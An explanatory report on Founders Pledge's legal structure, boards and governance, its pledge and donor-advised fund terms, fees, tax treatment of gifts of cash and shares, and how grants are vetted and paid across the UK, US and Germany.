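# Founders Pledge: its legal structure and how members' pledged money reaches grantees

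## The three charities and who governs them

Founders Pledge is a nonprofit that asks entrepreneurs and investors to pledge to charity part of the money they make from selling their companies. People who sign the pledge become members. Staff research charities, advise members on where to give, and run accounts through which members can give. The group launched in 2015 out of Founders Forum, a European network of technology entrepreneurs, according to Founders Pledge's *Our story*. Founders Pledge's *Donor Advised Fund* page reports $13.6 billion in pledges and $1.9 billion moved to charities over the group's first ten years, so most of what members have pledged has yet to reach a charity.

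The company behind the group dates from June 2013, a little before the launch, according to CorpSignals' *Founders Pledge Ltd*. It was previously called Founders Forum for Good and Founders for Good. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, registered it on 15 June 2015, according to its *Governance Founders Pledge Ltd* entry.

### Who owns the money in a member's account

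Founders Pledge offers its members a donor-advised fund (DAF), an account held by a charity called the sponsoring charity. The donor permanently gives cash or shares to the sponsoring charity, which legally owns everything in the account. The donor can then recommend grants from the account, and the charity may approve or refuse each recommendation.

Founders Pledge's *DAF Information Pack 2024*, written for US donors, compares a DAF to a "charitable bank account". The comparison fits the experience of using one, with deposits, a balance and an app, but is misleading about ownership. A bank owes its depositors their money back, whereas contributions to a DAF are irrevocable and the sponsoring charity owes the donor nothing. Founders Pledge also reserves to itself "all decisions regarding the sale or retention" of the securities that donors contribute.

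The reason is the tax relief. A US donor can deduct the gift when it enters the account, perhaps years before a working charity receives any of it. Tax authorities allow this because the gift is already complete, which it would not be if the donor could take the money back or order the charity to pay it out. Under US tax law's definition of a DAF, the sponsor likewise owns and controls the account, and the donor has the privilege of giving advice.

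Once a member's pledged money has gone into an account, who controls it depends on who controls the sponsoring charity. Founders Pledge has three sponsoring charities.

### The parent, its subsidiaries and a 45% stake

Founders Pledge Ltd, the UK parent, is a registered charity (number 1162201) and a company limited by guarantee. Instead of shareholders, it has legal members who promise to contribute a fixed sum if the company closes. According to Founders Pledge's *Trustees' Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2024, that sum is £1 each, and the trustees are the only legal members.

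The roughly 2,000 entrepreneurs Founders Pledge calls "members" are not members of the company and have no vote in it. The trustees are the company's directors, legally responsible for running the charity, and they are also the only people who can vote to hold the directors to account.

The charity's purposes, or objects, barely limit what the trustees can fund. The Charity Commission's *Governing document Founders Pledge Ltd* entry lists three. One is to improve how charities raise money, in particular by raising awareness among people in digital business. Another is to teach people in the technology industries how their business experience could make charities more effective. The last covers any purpose that is exclusively charitable under the law of England and Wales, pursued "in such manner as the trustees in their absolute discretion think fit". This purpose is broad enough to include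 the other two, and it lets the trustees fund malaria nets or AI safety research, as long as the work is charitable under that law.

According to the Charity Commission's summary, the trustees last amended the articles in January 2023. There is probably a newer version, because CorpSignals lists resolutions and an 18-page memorandum and articles of association among the company's latest filings, next to the notice of a trustee's departure in March 2026. The appointment rules described below come from the trustees' report of September 2025, so anyone who needs the exact rules would need to check the filed articles at Companies House, the UK company register.

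Founders Pledge Inc, the US subsidiary, is a Delaware non-stock corporation and a tax-exempt charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. It now holds most of the group's money. At the end of 2024 the whole group held £129.0 million in funds, of which £33.9 million was on the parent's own balance sheet. The subsidiaries therefore held roughly £95 million, nearly three quarters of the total, up from less than £6 million a year earlier. The US tax returns summarized on ProPublica's *Founders Pledge Inc* page match this, showing that net assets rose from $6.7 million at the end of 2023 to $116.2 million at the end of 2024, on revenue of $144.6 million. The UK trustees are at the top of the structure, but the US subsidiary's board is directly responsible for most of the money.

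Founders Pledge gGmbH, the German subsidiary, is a limited liability company with nonprofit status. It is the sponsoring charity for the accounts offered to German donors in Founders Pledge's *Give more, better* brochure. These donors can contribute only cash. *Our story* lists the UK trustees and the US directors but nobody for the German company.

Pledge Ventures Ltd is a separate company, not one of the group's charities. Founders Pledge Ltd owns 45% of its equity, recorded at £45 on the parent's balance sheet. This gives Founders Pledge influence but not control, so the group accounts include only its share of any Pledge Ventures profit, which was £7,914 in 2023 and nothing in 2024. Founders Pledge holds the stake to bring in future donations. Pledge Ventures made its first gifts to the charity in 2024, and the trustees expect it to become a key source of funding over the medium to long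 term.

The parent controls both subsidiaries because it can appoint their boards, according to the notes to the accounts. The trustees call both "wholly owned", but that cannot be literally true of Founders Pledge Inc, the American charity, because it is a non-stock corporation and has no shares to own.

The UK trustees' power to appoint the directors of Founders Pledge Inc is real, but it gives them less control than ownership suggests. They can choose directors whose judgment they trust and replace them later, but in between, the American board has to make its own decisions. *Legal Environment for Philanthropy in Europe* (Bater and de Munnich 2024), a guide to English charity law, explains that when a charity appoints directors to a company in which it holds shares, those directors owe their duties primarily to the company. US law governs the directors of Founders Pledge Inc, but their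 position is similar because they have to serve the US charity and its purposes.

### Private foundation or public charity?

US tax law divides 501(c)(3) organizations into public charities, which generally draw their support from many sources, and private foundations, which usually depend on one donor or a few. Private foundations face stricter rules on grants, and their donors get less generous deductions. The difference matters a lot to a founder who is about to donate shares.

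Founders Pledge Inc started as a private foundation and is probably now a public charity. It filed Form 990-PF, the private foundation return, in every year from 2016 to 2023 for which ProPublica has extracted the data (2019 is missing). For 2024 it filed Form 990 and reported that it operated a donor-advised fund. Form 990 covers 501(c) organizations "except private foundations", according to its printed heading (see, for example, Better Giving's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for the same year). The tax code also excludes private foundations from its definition of a sponsoring organization, the kind that operates donor-advised funds, so by reporting a fund of its own, Founders Pledge Inc implied that it was not a private foundation.

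The group's own descriptions of Founders Pledge Inc changed more slowly. The 2024 information pack described it only as a "US 501(c)(3)". The trustees' report, which the chair signed on 18 September 2025, described it as a "501(c)(3) private foundation". By 2026, Founders Pledge's *Give more, better* brochure for US donors described it as "a US 501(c)(3) public charity".

The trustees' wording conflicts with the corporation's own filing for 2024, the year they were reporting on. The sentence looks copied from an earlier year's report. The timing would fit, since the corporation filed its Form 990 on 3 November 2025, according to GrantWatch's *Founders Pledge INC* page, more than six weeks after the chair signed the trustees' report. Outside databases also disagree. GrantWatch labels the corporation a public charity, but the rating site Charity Navigator was still declining to rate it in April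 2026 because, according to its *Founders Pledge Inc* page, it does not evaluate private foundations.

A ruling from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, would settle the corporation's class. A tax return is only the charity's own account of its class, and a brochure is weaker evidence still. A donor can ask Founders Pledge for the determination letter, or look up the corporation's tax number, 37-1795297, in the IRS's public search tool, which gives each organization's class. The letter is more useful because it would also show when the change took effect and whether it came with conditions. One route out of private foundation status requires the organization to meet the public-charity test for 60 months in a row, and a corporation that took this route in 2024 would still be within that period.

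### The people on the boards

The table combines the Charity Commission's *Trustees Founders Pledge Ltd* list of June 2026 with the directors in the 2024 US return.

| Board | Name | Role | On the board since |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Vikrant Bhargava | Chair | June 2022 |
| UK | Luke Ding | Trustee | June 2022 |
| UK | Isobel Morton | Trustee | December 2023 |
| UK | Anna McKelvey | Trustee | January 2024 |
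| UK | Erin Platts | Trustee | May 2024 |
| UK | Andreas Haug | Trustee | September 2024 |
| US | David Goldberg | President and treasurer | 2016 or earlier |
| US | Sabrina Pourmand | Secretary | 2020 or earlier |
| US | Danielle Bayer | Director | November 2022 |
| US | Philippa Lawrence | Director | November 2022 |
| US | David Klein | Director | December 2023 |

Bhargava made his money in online gambling. According to CEGIS's *Vikrant Bhargava* biography, he co-founded PartyGaming, which entered the FTSE 100 when it floated in London in 2005. He now runs the investment company Veddis. He and his wife, Surbhi Virmani, set up the Veddis Foundation to fund what they judge the highest-impact opportunities in the UK, India and elsewhere, according to Founders Pledge. Ding trained in medicine, then worked in finance at NatWest and Merrill Lynch and became a senior partner at the fund manager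 Brevan Howard. He is now a full-time philanthropist. The causes he has supported include global health, farmed animals and "safeguarding future generations", according to Founders Pledge's *Luke Ding* page. That phrase often covers work on catastrophic risks, including those from AI.

No current member of the UK board joined before June 2022. The most recent member to leave was Robert Chapman, on 5 March 2026. According to Founders Pledge's *Rob Chapman* page, he ran Founders Intelligence, a consultancy inside Founders Forum, so his departure also removed a direct link to the network the charity came from.

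No UK trustee in 2024 was also a US director. Bayer, one of the five US directors, was on the corporation's payroll in 2022 and received $80,081 that year. She joined the board that November and received nothing in 2023 or 2024. Goldberg's position is more important because in 2024 he was both chief executive of the whole group, employed to carry out the UK trustees' strategy, and president and treasurer of the subsidiary that held most of the money.

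On 28 January 2026 the group announced that Charlotte Monico, its chief operating officer, would succeed Goldberg as chief executive and that he would be "Founder and President" (Goldberg, 2026, *Change and Continuity*). Monico worked at Boston Consulting Group, Google and the cloud company Cloudreach, according to Founders Pledge, and has been a pledge member since 2018. Goldberg wrote that his new role would leave more time for partnerships, testing new strategies and his other role at Pledge Ventures. The announcement does not mention the US board, where he already had the title of president. The 2024 return predates the handover, so it does not show whether he kept his board seat or the treasurer's job afterwards.

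### How the trustees choose each other, and what they delegate

A candidate for the UK board first meets existing trustees one by one. If at least two of them want to go ahead, the whole board votes, and the candidate needs the support of two thirds of the existing trustees. On a board of six, three trustees can therefore block a candidate. Only trustees take part in the selection. They are also the company's only legal members, so nobody else can vote a trustee off, though the regulator and the courts can step in when something has gone badly wrong.

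The trustees are responsible for strategy and oversight, and delegate operations to the chief executive and staff. The trustees approve the budget, the group's policies and the chief executive's pay, and review the pay of other senior staff each year. Two internal documents, the Signing Matrix and the Financial Approvals Matrix, set out which decisions staff may make and up to what amount. Founders Pledge's annual report does not list these decisions or their limits. Either trustees or senior staff can approve grants. Staff are supposed to refer high-risk or novel decisions to the board, which depends on staff recognising which decisions are novel.

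English law allows the board to delegate in this way if the governing document provides for it, but the board remains legally responsible for what its staff do, as Bater and de Munnich point out. Trustees who act imprudently or break the charity's rules may have to repay any resulting loss themselves. No trustee received pay or expenses in 2023 or 2024.

Two committees help the trustees. The Audit and Risk Committee advises on whether management is dealing with risks effectively and reports to the trustees at every meeting. Under the 2024 US information pack, staff must also consult it if they want to hold donated securities instead of selling them at once. The four members listed on the *Our story* page (Andrew Patey, Chris Willis Pickup, Mandy Girder and Natalie Fletcher) are not trustees, so they give the board some outside advice, although the committee can only make recommendations.

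The Investment Committee consists of Azzurra Bruni, Mark Doherty and Stephen Zinser, again all from outside the board. The bank UBS and other outside managers invest the money, and the trustees consider any unusual or speculative asset case by case. Founders Pledge also lists seven general advisers with backgrounds in philanthropy, research and business, including Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a long-standing funder of AI safety work. Advisers can make introductions and offer opinions but have no vote on either board.

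### What this guards against

Neither the parent nor the US corporation has shares, so no investor can acquire a majority or draw a dividend. English law lets founders write some protections for themselves into a charity's governing document, but it does not let them override the trustees' decisions. The two-thirds rule makes it hard for one trustee to fill the board with friends. The auditor, Crowe, gave the 2024 accounts a clean opinion and charged £14,087 for a separate audit of the US subsidiary.

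The arrangement offers much less protection against a board whose trustees share a blind spot, because they will tend to pick successors who share it too. The members whose pledges make up the $13.6 billion have no formal way to object, though they can give elsewhere. Large donors can do the same, and their choice carries more weight, so the staff will listen to them even if they have no board seat. The trustees list among their risks that people and institutions outside the membership supply 47% of the income that pays for operations, and that a small number of donors give most of the money for recommended charities.

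There is a sensible case for the chief executive's seat on the US board, since it ties the subsidiary to the group's strategy and four other directors could outvote him. But it also meant that in 2024 the UK trustees supervised their largest pool of money partly through the person who ran it. The US directors should have been an independent check on management, yet the head of management was their president and treasurer. No UK trustee sat on the US board, so the UK board would have learned of a problem from staff reports, the Audit and Risk Committee or the auditor. Its strongest remedy, replacing directors, works only after something has gone wrong.

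The handover to Monico may have reduced this overlap, since the head of staff and the US president are now different people if Goldberg still holds the American post. The handover did not remove his role at Pledge Ventures, where someone other than the charity owns 55% of the equity. The Charity Commission lists the charity as having a general conflict of interest policy and a separate one for trustees. Goldberg is not a UK trustee, so the general policy would have to cover him.

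## From a founder's pledge to a donor-advised account

Money usually takes years to reach a Founders Pledge account. An entrepreneur signs the pledge, waits for a liquidity event (a company sale, stock market listing or anything else that turns shares into money), decides where to give, opens an account if they want one, and contributes cash or shares. The money belongs to the member until that last step.

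### What a member signs

A founder who pledges future proceeds must commit at least 5% of them, according to Founders Pledge's *FAQ*. The average is over 10%, and some serial entrepreneurs pledge everything. Someone who already has money can pledge a fixed sum instead. A member can also make a Progressive Pledge, in which the percentage changes at thresholds the member sets, such as 10% up to a certain amount and 50% above it.

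The pledge covers the member's personal proceeds, so it needs no approval from the company's board or investors. If the member never sells, or makes nothing from the shares, the pledge is void. Signing takes two minutes, according to the group's head of growth, Emily Hoble, in *The top five reasons why founders hesitate to pledge*.

Members can give to any nonprofit anywhere, including a foundation of their own, and they don't have to use a Founders Pledge account. Some donations to US 501(c)(4) advocacy groups count towards the pledge, but donations to candidates, parties and political action committees don't. Money in a charitable LLC, a private company some donors use for giving, counts only when it goes to a charity. An impact investment counts if the member makes it with money already in a charitable vehicle, and it counts from the date that money went in.

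The rule on impact investments implies that a member can fulfil the pledge by paying into a DAF or foundation, before any working charity has received a grant. Founders Pledge gives no deadline for donating after a sale, and according to its UK brochure, the UK account has no spend-down policy. A founder could therefore fulfil the pledge and leave the money invested for a decade.

### Is the pledge legally binding?

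Older descriptions called the pledge legally binding. 80,000 Hours' *One of the most exciting new effective altruist organisations* (2015) reported $64 million in "legally binding pledges of equity", with a minimum of 2%. A Cambridge talk notice from about a year later, talks.cam's *How I Raised $178 Million for Effective Charity in Under Two Years*, used the same phrase and the same minimum. EA Funds, a platform for donations to effective charities, also told donors that every member makes a legally binding pledge. Around the start of 2024, Goldberg was still describing a one-page contract in which members promise that if they sell shares and make money, they will donate a percentage of it to causes they choose.

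Founders Pledge now uses softer language, calling the pledge a "personal commitment" and an "intention-setting mechanism", and itself an "accountability partner". It does not say whether a member who sells and gives nothing has broken a contract. The Giving Pledge, a similar scheme for billionaires, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that its pledge is a moral commitment and not a legal one.

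Founders Pledge does not appear to have published the text of its pledge or publicly said whether it would enforce it. The public record therefore doesn't show whether the terms have changed or only the marketing has.

Even a signed contract would be hard to enforce. English courts generally will not enforce a promise to make a gift unless the donor made it by deed or received something in return. American courts are more willing to enforce pledges to charities, though the rules vary by state. Because the member can choose any nonprofit, no particular charity could claim the money, and Founders Pledge would struggle to show a loss. Suing a member would probably also discourage other founders from joining. A charity hoping for money from a pledge should treat it as a serious statement of intent. A founder about to sign should check the document for words such as "deed" or "legally bound".

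### Waiting for a sale

An exit comes, on average, roughly seven years after a series A round (a start-up's first large venture investment), according to Goldberg in *A conversation with David Goldberg, September 22, 2017* (2017), notes by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that had funded the group. Some exits also pay out slowly, because the founder sells only part of a holding or the buyer locks up part of the price for years.

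In the meantime, Founders Pledge has to value the pledge. In 2017 it multiplied the company's valuation by the founder's shareholding and by the percentage pledged. A founder with 20% of a company valued at $100 million who pledged 10% would add $2 million to the total. The formula does not discount for the chance that the company fails, which is high for a young start-up.

The trustees use a much stricter test in the accounts, recording income only when the group is entitled to it, will probably receive it and can measure it. They don't record pledges until the money arrives, because a member might give through a private foundation or another charity instead, according to Founders Pledge's accounts for 2024. In that year 130 new members pledged $549 million (£430 million), which counted as income only if it arrived. The £243 million that the group recorded as donations came from older pledges,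 wealthy partners and other donors.

By December 2026 the Founders Pledge website showed three running totals.

| Total | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| $13.6 billion pledged | The estimated size of members' commitments | How much members will ever receive, or give |
| $1.9 billion moved to the charitable sector | Money that donors have given up for good | How much came from pledges, and how much still sits in accounts |
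| $500 million to recommended opportunities | Giving to charities and projects that the group's researchers chose | How much donors would have given to them anyway |

The $1.9 billion moved is 14% of the $13.6 billion pledged, but this is not the share of pledges that members have fulfilled. Many pledges are not yet due, some never will be, and much of the money moved comes from people who are not fulfilling a pledge. In 2024 one non-member gave $40 million, most of it for the group's Climate Fund. Donors in the Philanthropy Partnership programme, which serves the ultra-wealthy, supplied over $85 million of the $143 million that went to recommended opportunities that year. To measure fulfilment, Founders Pledge would have to publish how much its members have received from exits, how much of that they owed and how much they have paid. It did something close to this in 2017, when it told Open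 Philanthropy of 29 exits that should yield $18.24 million for charity.

The totals are more useful for tracking growth. Founders Pledge's *10 Year Impact Report* put pledges at nearly $11 billion and donations at $1.4 billion by March 2025. Over the next 21 months, pledges grew by roughly $2.6 billion and donations by about $0.5 billion, so the gap between them is still widening.

### Choosing where to give, and opening an account

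Founders can pledge equity now and choose the charities later. In *YC and Founders Pledge*, Sam Altman (2016) used this as a selling point to founders at the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. In 2017, the research director interviewed members after an exit about their ethics and interests, sent tailored recommendations six to eight weeks later, and then held a second call. Advice is still free and optional. At the end of 2024, the group had 96 live recommendations, which it thought could absorb about $2.5 billion in total, less than a quarter of what members had pledged.

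A member who wants an account asks their community manager to open one. Partner organizations can have accounts too, and other people can apply through a contact form. The table compares the three countries, using the March 2026 brochures for the UK and US and an April 2025 brochure for Germany.

| | UK | US | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening minimum | £10,000, $10,000 or €10,000 | $10,000 | €10,000 |
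| Assets, Core | Cash, listed securities, crypto | Cash, listed securities, crypto | Cash (one account type) |
| Assets, Premium | The same, plus private shares and other complex assets | The same, plus private shares and other complex assets | Not offered |
| Annual fee, Core | None | None | None |
| Annual fee, Premium | 0.45% of the first £375,000, falling in steps to 0.15% above £3.75 million | 0.45% of the first $500,000, falling in steps to 0.15% above $5 million | Not offered |
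| Investments, Premium | Liquidity fund or three portfolios | Money market fund or three portfolios | None |
| Investment costs | 0.27% for the liquidity fund, 0.47% for the portfolios | 0.18% for the money market fund, 0.22–0.24% for the portfolios | None |
| Returns on Core balances | Founders Pledge keeps them | Founders Pledge keeps them | Not applicable |

Fees are negotiated for balances above £7.5 million or $10 million. Members with at least £1.5 million or $2 million can also ask Founders Pledge to hire an investment adviser of their choice, though it may refuse.

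The American and British "Conservative" portfolios are both for members who plan to make grants within two years, but the American one holds 17% in shares and the British one holds 40%, which is a lot for money that a charity may need next year. UK accounts in euros can use only the liquidity fund.

German donors have less choice and less time. Under the "two year rule", German tax law generally requires a charity to spend what it receives by the end of the second calendar year after the year it arrives.

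Core can cost a donor far more than Premium, even though it looks free. Founders Pledge puts Core balances into low-risk money market or liquidity funds, and any gain or loss goes to its operating budget. If such a fund yields 4%, a $3 million balance earns $120,000 a year, all of which goes to Founders Pledge rather than the donor's intended charities. Core suits someone who plans to grant the money within weeks or who is happy to support Founders Pledge this way.

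Donors did not have this choice until recently. The 2024 US information pack offered investments with no general administration fee, and Founders Pledge covered the cost through fundraising. The new terms give it a reason to prefer that money stay in the accounts, since both the Premium fee and the Core returns grow with the balance. It has reduced this incentive for Premium accounts by subtracting a donor's grants to recommended opportunities, thematic funds or its own operations from the balance before calculating that month's fee. A US donor who gives at least $25,000 to its operations over 12 months pays no administration fee.

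### Tax relief on cash and shares

Tax relief depends on what the donor gives and where they pay tax. These are the main rules for 2026, assuming the donor has held the shares for more than a year and the US sponsor is a public charity.

| Gift | UK taxpayer | US taxpayer |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Gift Aid: the charity claims £25 for every £100, and higher-rate taxpayers claim more for themselves | Deduction of up to 60% of income |
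| Listed shares | No capital gains tax, and the donor deducts the market value from taxable income | No capital gains tax, and a deduction at market value of up to 30% of income |
| Private shares | No capital gains tax, but no income tax relief | No capital gains tax, and a deduction at appraised value of up to 30% of income |

Americans can carry unused deductions forward for five years. A tax law passed in July 2025 made the deductions slightly less generous from 2026. Donors can deduct only the part of their giving that exceeds 0.5% of their income, and people in the top tax bracket lose about 5% of what remains.

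The benefits page of the UK brochure lists "an immediate tax deduction" for gifts that include private securities. This is wrong for private shares, because UK donors get no income tax relief on them. The wording may have come from the American brochure.

A British founder gains little by giving private shares to charity before a sale rather than cash afterwards. Suppose the shares are worth £1 million, cost the founder almost nothing and would bear capital gains tax at 24%. Giving them away costs the founder the £760,000 they would have kept after tax. If the founder instead sells the shares and gives £800,000 in cash, the charity can claim £200,000 in Gift Aid and still receives £1 million. Gift Aid also widens the band in which the founder's gains are taxed at 18%, which saves the founder up to £60,000. With the full saving, the cash gift costs £740,000, slightly less than giving the shares,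 and nobody has to value or transfer stock in a private company.

The calculation is different for Americans and depends largely on the sponsor's tax class. A donor who gives private shares to a public charity can deduct what the shares are worth, but one who gives them to a private foundation can generally deduct only what they paid for them, which for a founder is often close to zero. This restriction does not apply to listed shares.

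This probably explains why the older US accounts relied on a partner for gifts of private shares. The 2024 information pack directed members to give them through National Philanthropic Trust (NPT), a public charity with its own donor-advised funds. According to the trustees' report, US account holders became able to contribute private shares in 2024, the year Founders Pledge Inc stopped filing as a private foundation.

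### A $14 million exit

An American founder who has pledged 10% of proceeds up to $10 million and 50% above that, and whose shares sell for $14 million, would owe $3 million to charity. Of that, $1 million comes from the first $10 million and $2 million from the remaining $4 million. This calculation uses proceeds before tax. The FAQ doesn't specify whether to do so, but an illustration that Founders Pledge published around 2021 calculates a pledge that way, and includes any shares the founder gives away before the sale.

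In a US Premium account, a steady $3 million balance costs $8,500 a year.

| Part of the balance | Rate | Annual fee |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 0.45% | $2,250 |
| Next $500,000 | 0.30% | $1,500 |
| Next $1.5 million | 0.25% | $3,750 |
| Last $500,000 | 0.20% | $1,000 |
| Total: $3 million | | $8,500 |

Investment costs are extra. The Moderate portfolio, half in shares, would add about $6,600, for a total of roughly 0.5% a year.

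The choice between shares and cash involves much larger sums. In this example, the shares cost the founder almost nothing, the founder has no other income, and the gain is taxed federally at 23.8% (20% capital gains tax plus a 3.8% tax on investment income). The example leaves out state tax.

| | $3 million in shares before the sale | $3 million in cash after it |
|---|---|---|
| Gain the founder pays tax on | $11 million | $14 million |
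| Tax before the deduction | $2.62 million | $3.33 million |
| Tax saved by the deduction | $0.56 million | $0.55 million |
| Founder keeps | $8.94 million | $8.22 million |

The charity gets $3 million either way, but the founder is about $717,000 better off giving shares. Nearly all of the difference is capital gains tax that neither the founder nor the charity pays on the donated shares. If Founders Pledge Inc were a private foundation, a founder giving shares would lose almost the whole deduction, worth about $560,000 in this example, so there is good reason to see its tax determination letter before giving.

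Founders Pledge gives a more favorable example, in which "Jessica", a Californian selling her company for $50 million, gives $5 million in private shares at an effective cost of about $600,000, a quarter of what the same gift would cost her in cash. These figures are right only if each dollar she deducts saves her about 50 cents in tax, which is close to the combined top rate on salary in California. But her money comes from selling a company, and the federal rate on that kind of gain is much lower. The example also predates the 2026 limits.

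Some founders would gain little by giving shares before a sale. US law exempts gains on many start-up shares from federal tax, often up to $10 million, or $15 million for shares issued after 4 July 2025. A founder whose whole gain is exempt has no federal capital gains tax to avoid, and may have little taxable income to set a deduction against.

The founder has to give the shares before the sale is practically certain, or the tax authority can treat the gain as the founder's. In *Estate of Hoensheid v. Commissioner* (2023), the US Tax Court ruled against a couple who had given shares in a family company to a donor-advised fund two days before the sale closed. They owed tax on the gain and lost their deduction because their appraisal did not meet the rules. Giving private shares requires a Premium account, and Founders Pledge can charge the legal and due diligence costs to that account.

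A founder who gives shares early enough to satisfy the tax authority does so before knowing whether the sale will happen. Although a pledge is void without an exit, a gift of shares is irrevocable, so Founders Pledge keeps the shares even if the buyer withdraws.

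## From the account to a grant

To make a grant, a member picks a charity and an amount in Founders Pledge's app. Staff check the recipient, someone with authority approves or refuses the grant, and the sponsoring charity pays it. The member can also give relatives and advisers access to the account.

The balance has to cover the grant and any fees. Founders Pledge says a request that would leave less than 20% of the current balance may take longer because of market risk. Investments can fall between the request and the payment, and the small amount left in the account might not cover the loss.

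### What staff check

The Philanthropic Services team does the due diligence, and how much it does depends on the recipient. Founders Pledge's *Impact-first grant-making* describes a quick check for charities that an outside regulator already supervises. Staff look much harder at organizations outside the US, UK and Germany, at those that are not registered nonprofits, and at every charity that Founders Pledge recommends. Recommended charities get this extra scrutiny because the researchers often favor new or unusual organizations with a short track record.

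These higher-risk recipients must send at least their registration documents, recent accounts, a recent annual report or summary of activities, and a list of board members and executives. Staff check that the work is charitable and look for fraud, money laundering, conflicts of interest and payments that would help the donor evade tax. They also ask whether the organization is ineffective or already has too much money. If it works with children or vulnerable adults, they read its safeguarding policy and confirm it runs background checks. If it is in a country with a poor corruption score, they may ask for more documents, such as a conflict of interest policy.

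Monitoring continues after payment. A recipient that doesn't confirm receipt or won't report on its spending counts as a risk in its own right.

### What leads to a refusal

Two internal policies govern these decisions, the Due Diligence and Grant-Making Policy and the Zero Harm Grant-making Policy. Founders Pledge summarizes them but does not appear to have published either in full or said how many recommendations it refuses. A member can still work out the main grounds for refusal from the summaries and the law.

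The sponsoring charity can pay only for charitable work, so it cannot fund a candidate's election campaign. US law also penalizes grants from a DAF to individuals and grants that give the donor more than an incidental benefit. A donor who used an account to pay a child's school fees, for example, could owe a tax of 125% of the benefit.

The Zero Harm policy goes further than the law. It covers discrimination, hate speech, harmful gender practices and stereotyping, proselytization, disregard for the rights of women or children, cruelty to animals or the environment, and threats to human rights. Advancing religion is a charitable purpose in England, so the policy could exclude a missionary charity that Founders Pledge could legally fund. Other terms are vaguer, and it is unclear from the summary whether medical research on animals counts as cruelty. Signs of harm lead to "further review" rather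 than automatic refusal, so hard cases depend on staff judgment.

Founders Pledge probably has little basis for refusing a grant as ineffective, because it also tells members that they can support any nonprofit. It says that it guided $238 million to charity in 2024, of which $143 million went to recommended opportunities. The other $95 million, two fifths of the total, went to organizations that its researchers had not recommended.

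### The donor's choice and the charity's decision

The Philanthropic Services team recommends each grant for approval by the trustees or by senior staff with delegated authority. The trustees describe this as one process for the whole group. Legally, though, Founders Pledge Inc decides on grants from US accounts, so its directors or someone acting for them must approve those grants.

In practice the donor decides almost everything, including which charity receives the money, how much and when. Staff have little reason to object if the checks find no problem, and a sponsor that often refused grants would lose donors to its competitors.

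If Founders Pledge refuses a grant, the member can suggest another charity but has no legal right to insist on the original one.

### Grants across borders

A grant is domestic if the recipient is in the same country as the sponsoring charity that holds the account, so a grant from a US account to a UK charity is international. Under an earlier rule in Founders Pledge's *DAF Information Pack* (2024), grants between the US, UK and Germany also counted as domestic.

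The minimum is $1,000 for a domestic grant and $10,000 for an international or complex one. Recommended opportunities have a $1,000 minimum wherever they are. The minimums for UK and German accounts are the same numbers in pounds and euros.

US tax law makes foreign grants from a US account more work. A DAF sponsor that pays a foreign charity without following an approved route owes a tax of 20% of the grant, and a manager who knowingly agreed to the payment can owe another 5%, up to $10,000. Some recipients avoid this problem because the IRS has already recognized them as public charities or because they are foreign government bodies. For most others, Founders Pledge Inc must use either an equivalency determination, which examines the whole organization, or expenditure responsibility, which tracks the particular grant.

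| | Equivalency determination | Expenditure responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| What the sponsor must establish | The recipient is the equivalent of a US public charity | The recipient will spend this grant on charitable work |
| Before payment | The recipient supplies its governing documents and finances, and a qualified US tax adviser gives a written opinion | The sponsor investigates the recipient and signs an agreement on how it will use the money |
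| Use of the money | Any of the recipient's charitable work | Only the agreed purpose, with the money in a separate fund |
| After payment | No special US reports on this grant, though the opinion expires | The recipient reports every year until it has spent the money. The sponsor reports to the IRS and must try to recover anything misspent |

Equivalency is better for a charity that can get it, because the charity can then spend the grant on rent or salaries like any other income. But the test applies American standards for charities. Most applicants have to show broad public support over five years, usually about a third of their income, so a good charity with one large backer can fail. Some countries, including Germany, also let the founders of a nonprofit company take back their initial capital when it closes, which the US rules don't allow. Founders Pledge's German subsidiary is such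 a company.

Expenditure responsibility can also be used for grants to businesses. In 2022 Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund paid Vox Media, a private company, to report on a conference reviewing the Biological Weapons Convention. Staff checked the project budget to make sure the money would pay for charitable work. They couldn't have used expenditure responsibility to fund Vox's general business.

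Founders Pledge mentions only expenditure responsibility when it explains how it pays foreign organizations from the US. It may also use equivalency determinations, but a UK charity expecting a grant should ask before budgeting the money as unrestricted.

A UK account doesn't need either procedure. An English charity that sends money abroad has to take reasonable steps to ensure that the recipient uses it for charitable purposes. A charity that doesn't take those steps can lose tax relief on the amount.

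### A $500,000 grant to a UK charity

A US account holder who grants $500,000 to a UK charity pays a $1,000 international fee and a $35 processing fee. Founders Pledge waives the processing fee if the charity is a recommended opportunity. The international fee covers what Founders Pledge pays outside firms, and its US brochure lists no waiver for it. The same grant from a UK account is domestic and costs $35, or £25 if the account is in pounds. There is no charge if the charity is a recommended opportunity.

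| Grant to a UK charity | Fees from a US account | Fees from a UK dollar account |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000, recommended | $1,000 (0.2%) | None |
| $500,000, not recommended | $1,035 (0.2%) | $35 |
| $10,000, not recommended | $1,035 (10%) | $35 |
| $1,000, recommended | $1,000 (100%) | None |

The fees hardly matter for a large grant, but they are high relative to a small one. On these terms, an American who gives $1,000 to a recommended British charity pays as much in fees as the charity receives.

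The account would need about $626,000 to stay above the 20% level after the $500,000 grant. If it held $600,000, the member could still make the grant but might have to wait longer.

Saving $1,000 is a poor reason for an American to use the UK account, because US taxpayers generally can't deduct gifts to British charities. The deduction on $500,000 can be worth up to about $175,000. A better option is to check whether the recipient has an American affiliate with its own 501(c)(3) status. A grant to the affiliate would be domestic, so it would incur no international fee and require neither special procedure.

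The UK terms are less clear about fees for grants abroad. The Founders Pledge brochure lists no international fee for UK accounts, but a footnote mentions a charge for the outside costs of international grants. The footnote may be left over from the US version, so a UK member giving abroad may want to ask whether the charge applies.

Americans seem to use the cross-border route rarely. Kindora's *Founders Pledge* page, a database entry compiled from US tax filings, lists about 246 grants by Founders Pledge Inc. Four of them, worth $5 million, went to recipients in the UK, and more than 90% went to recipients in the US.

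### Money in and money out

The Charity Commission's *Financial history Founders Pledge Ltd* gives the income and grants of the whole group for five years.

| Year | Income | Grants | Grants as a share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £19.8 million | £6.2 million | 32% |
| 2021 | £41.8 million | £32.0 million | 77% |
| 2022 | £53.7 million | £41.3 million | 77% |
| 2023 | £111.3 million | £101.1 million | 91% |
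| 2024 | £245.8 million | £148.9 million | 61% |

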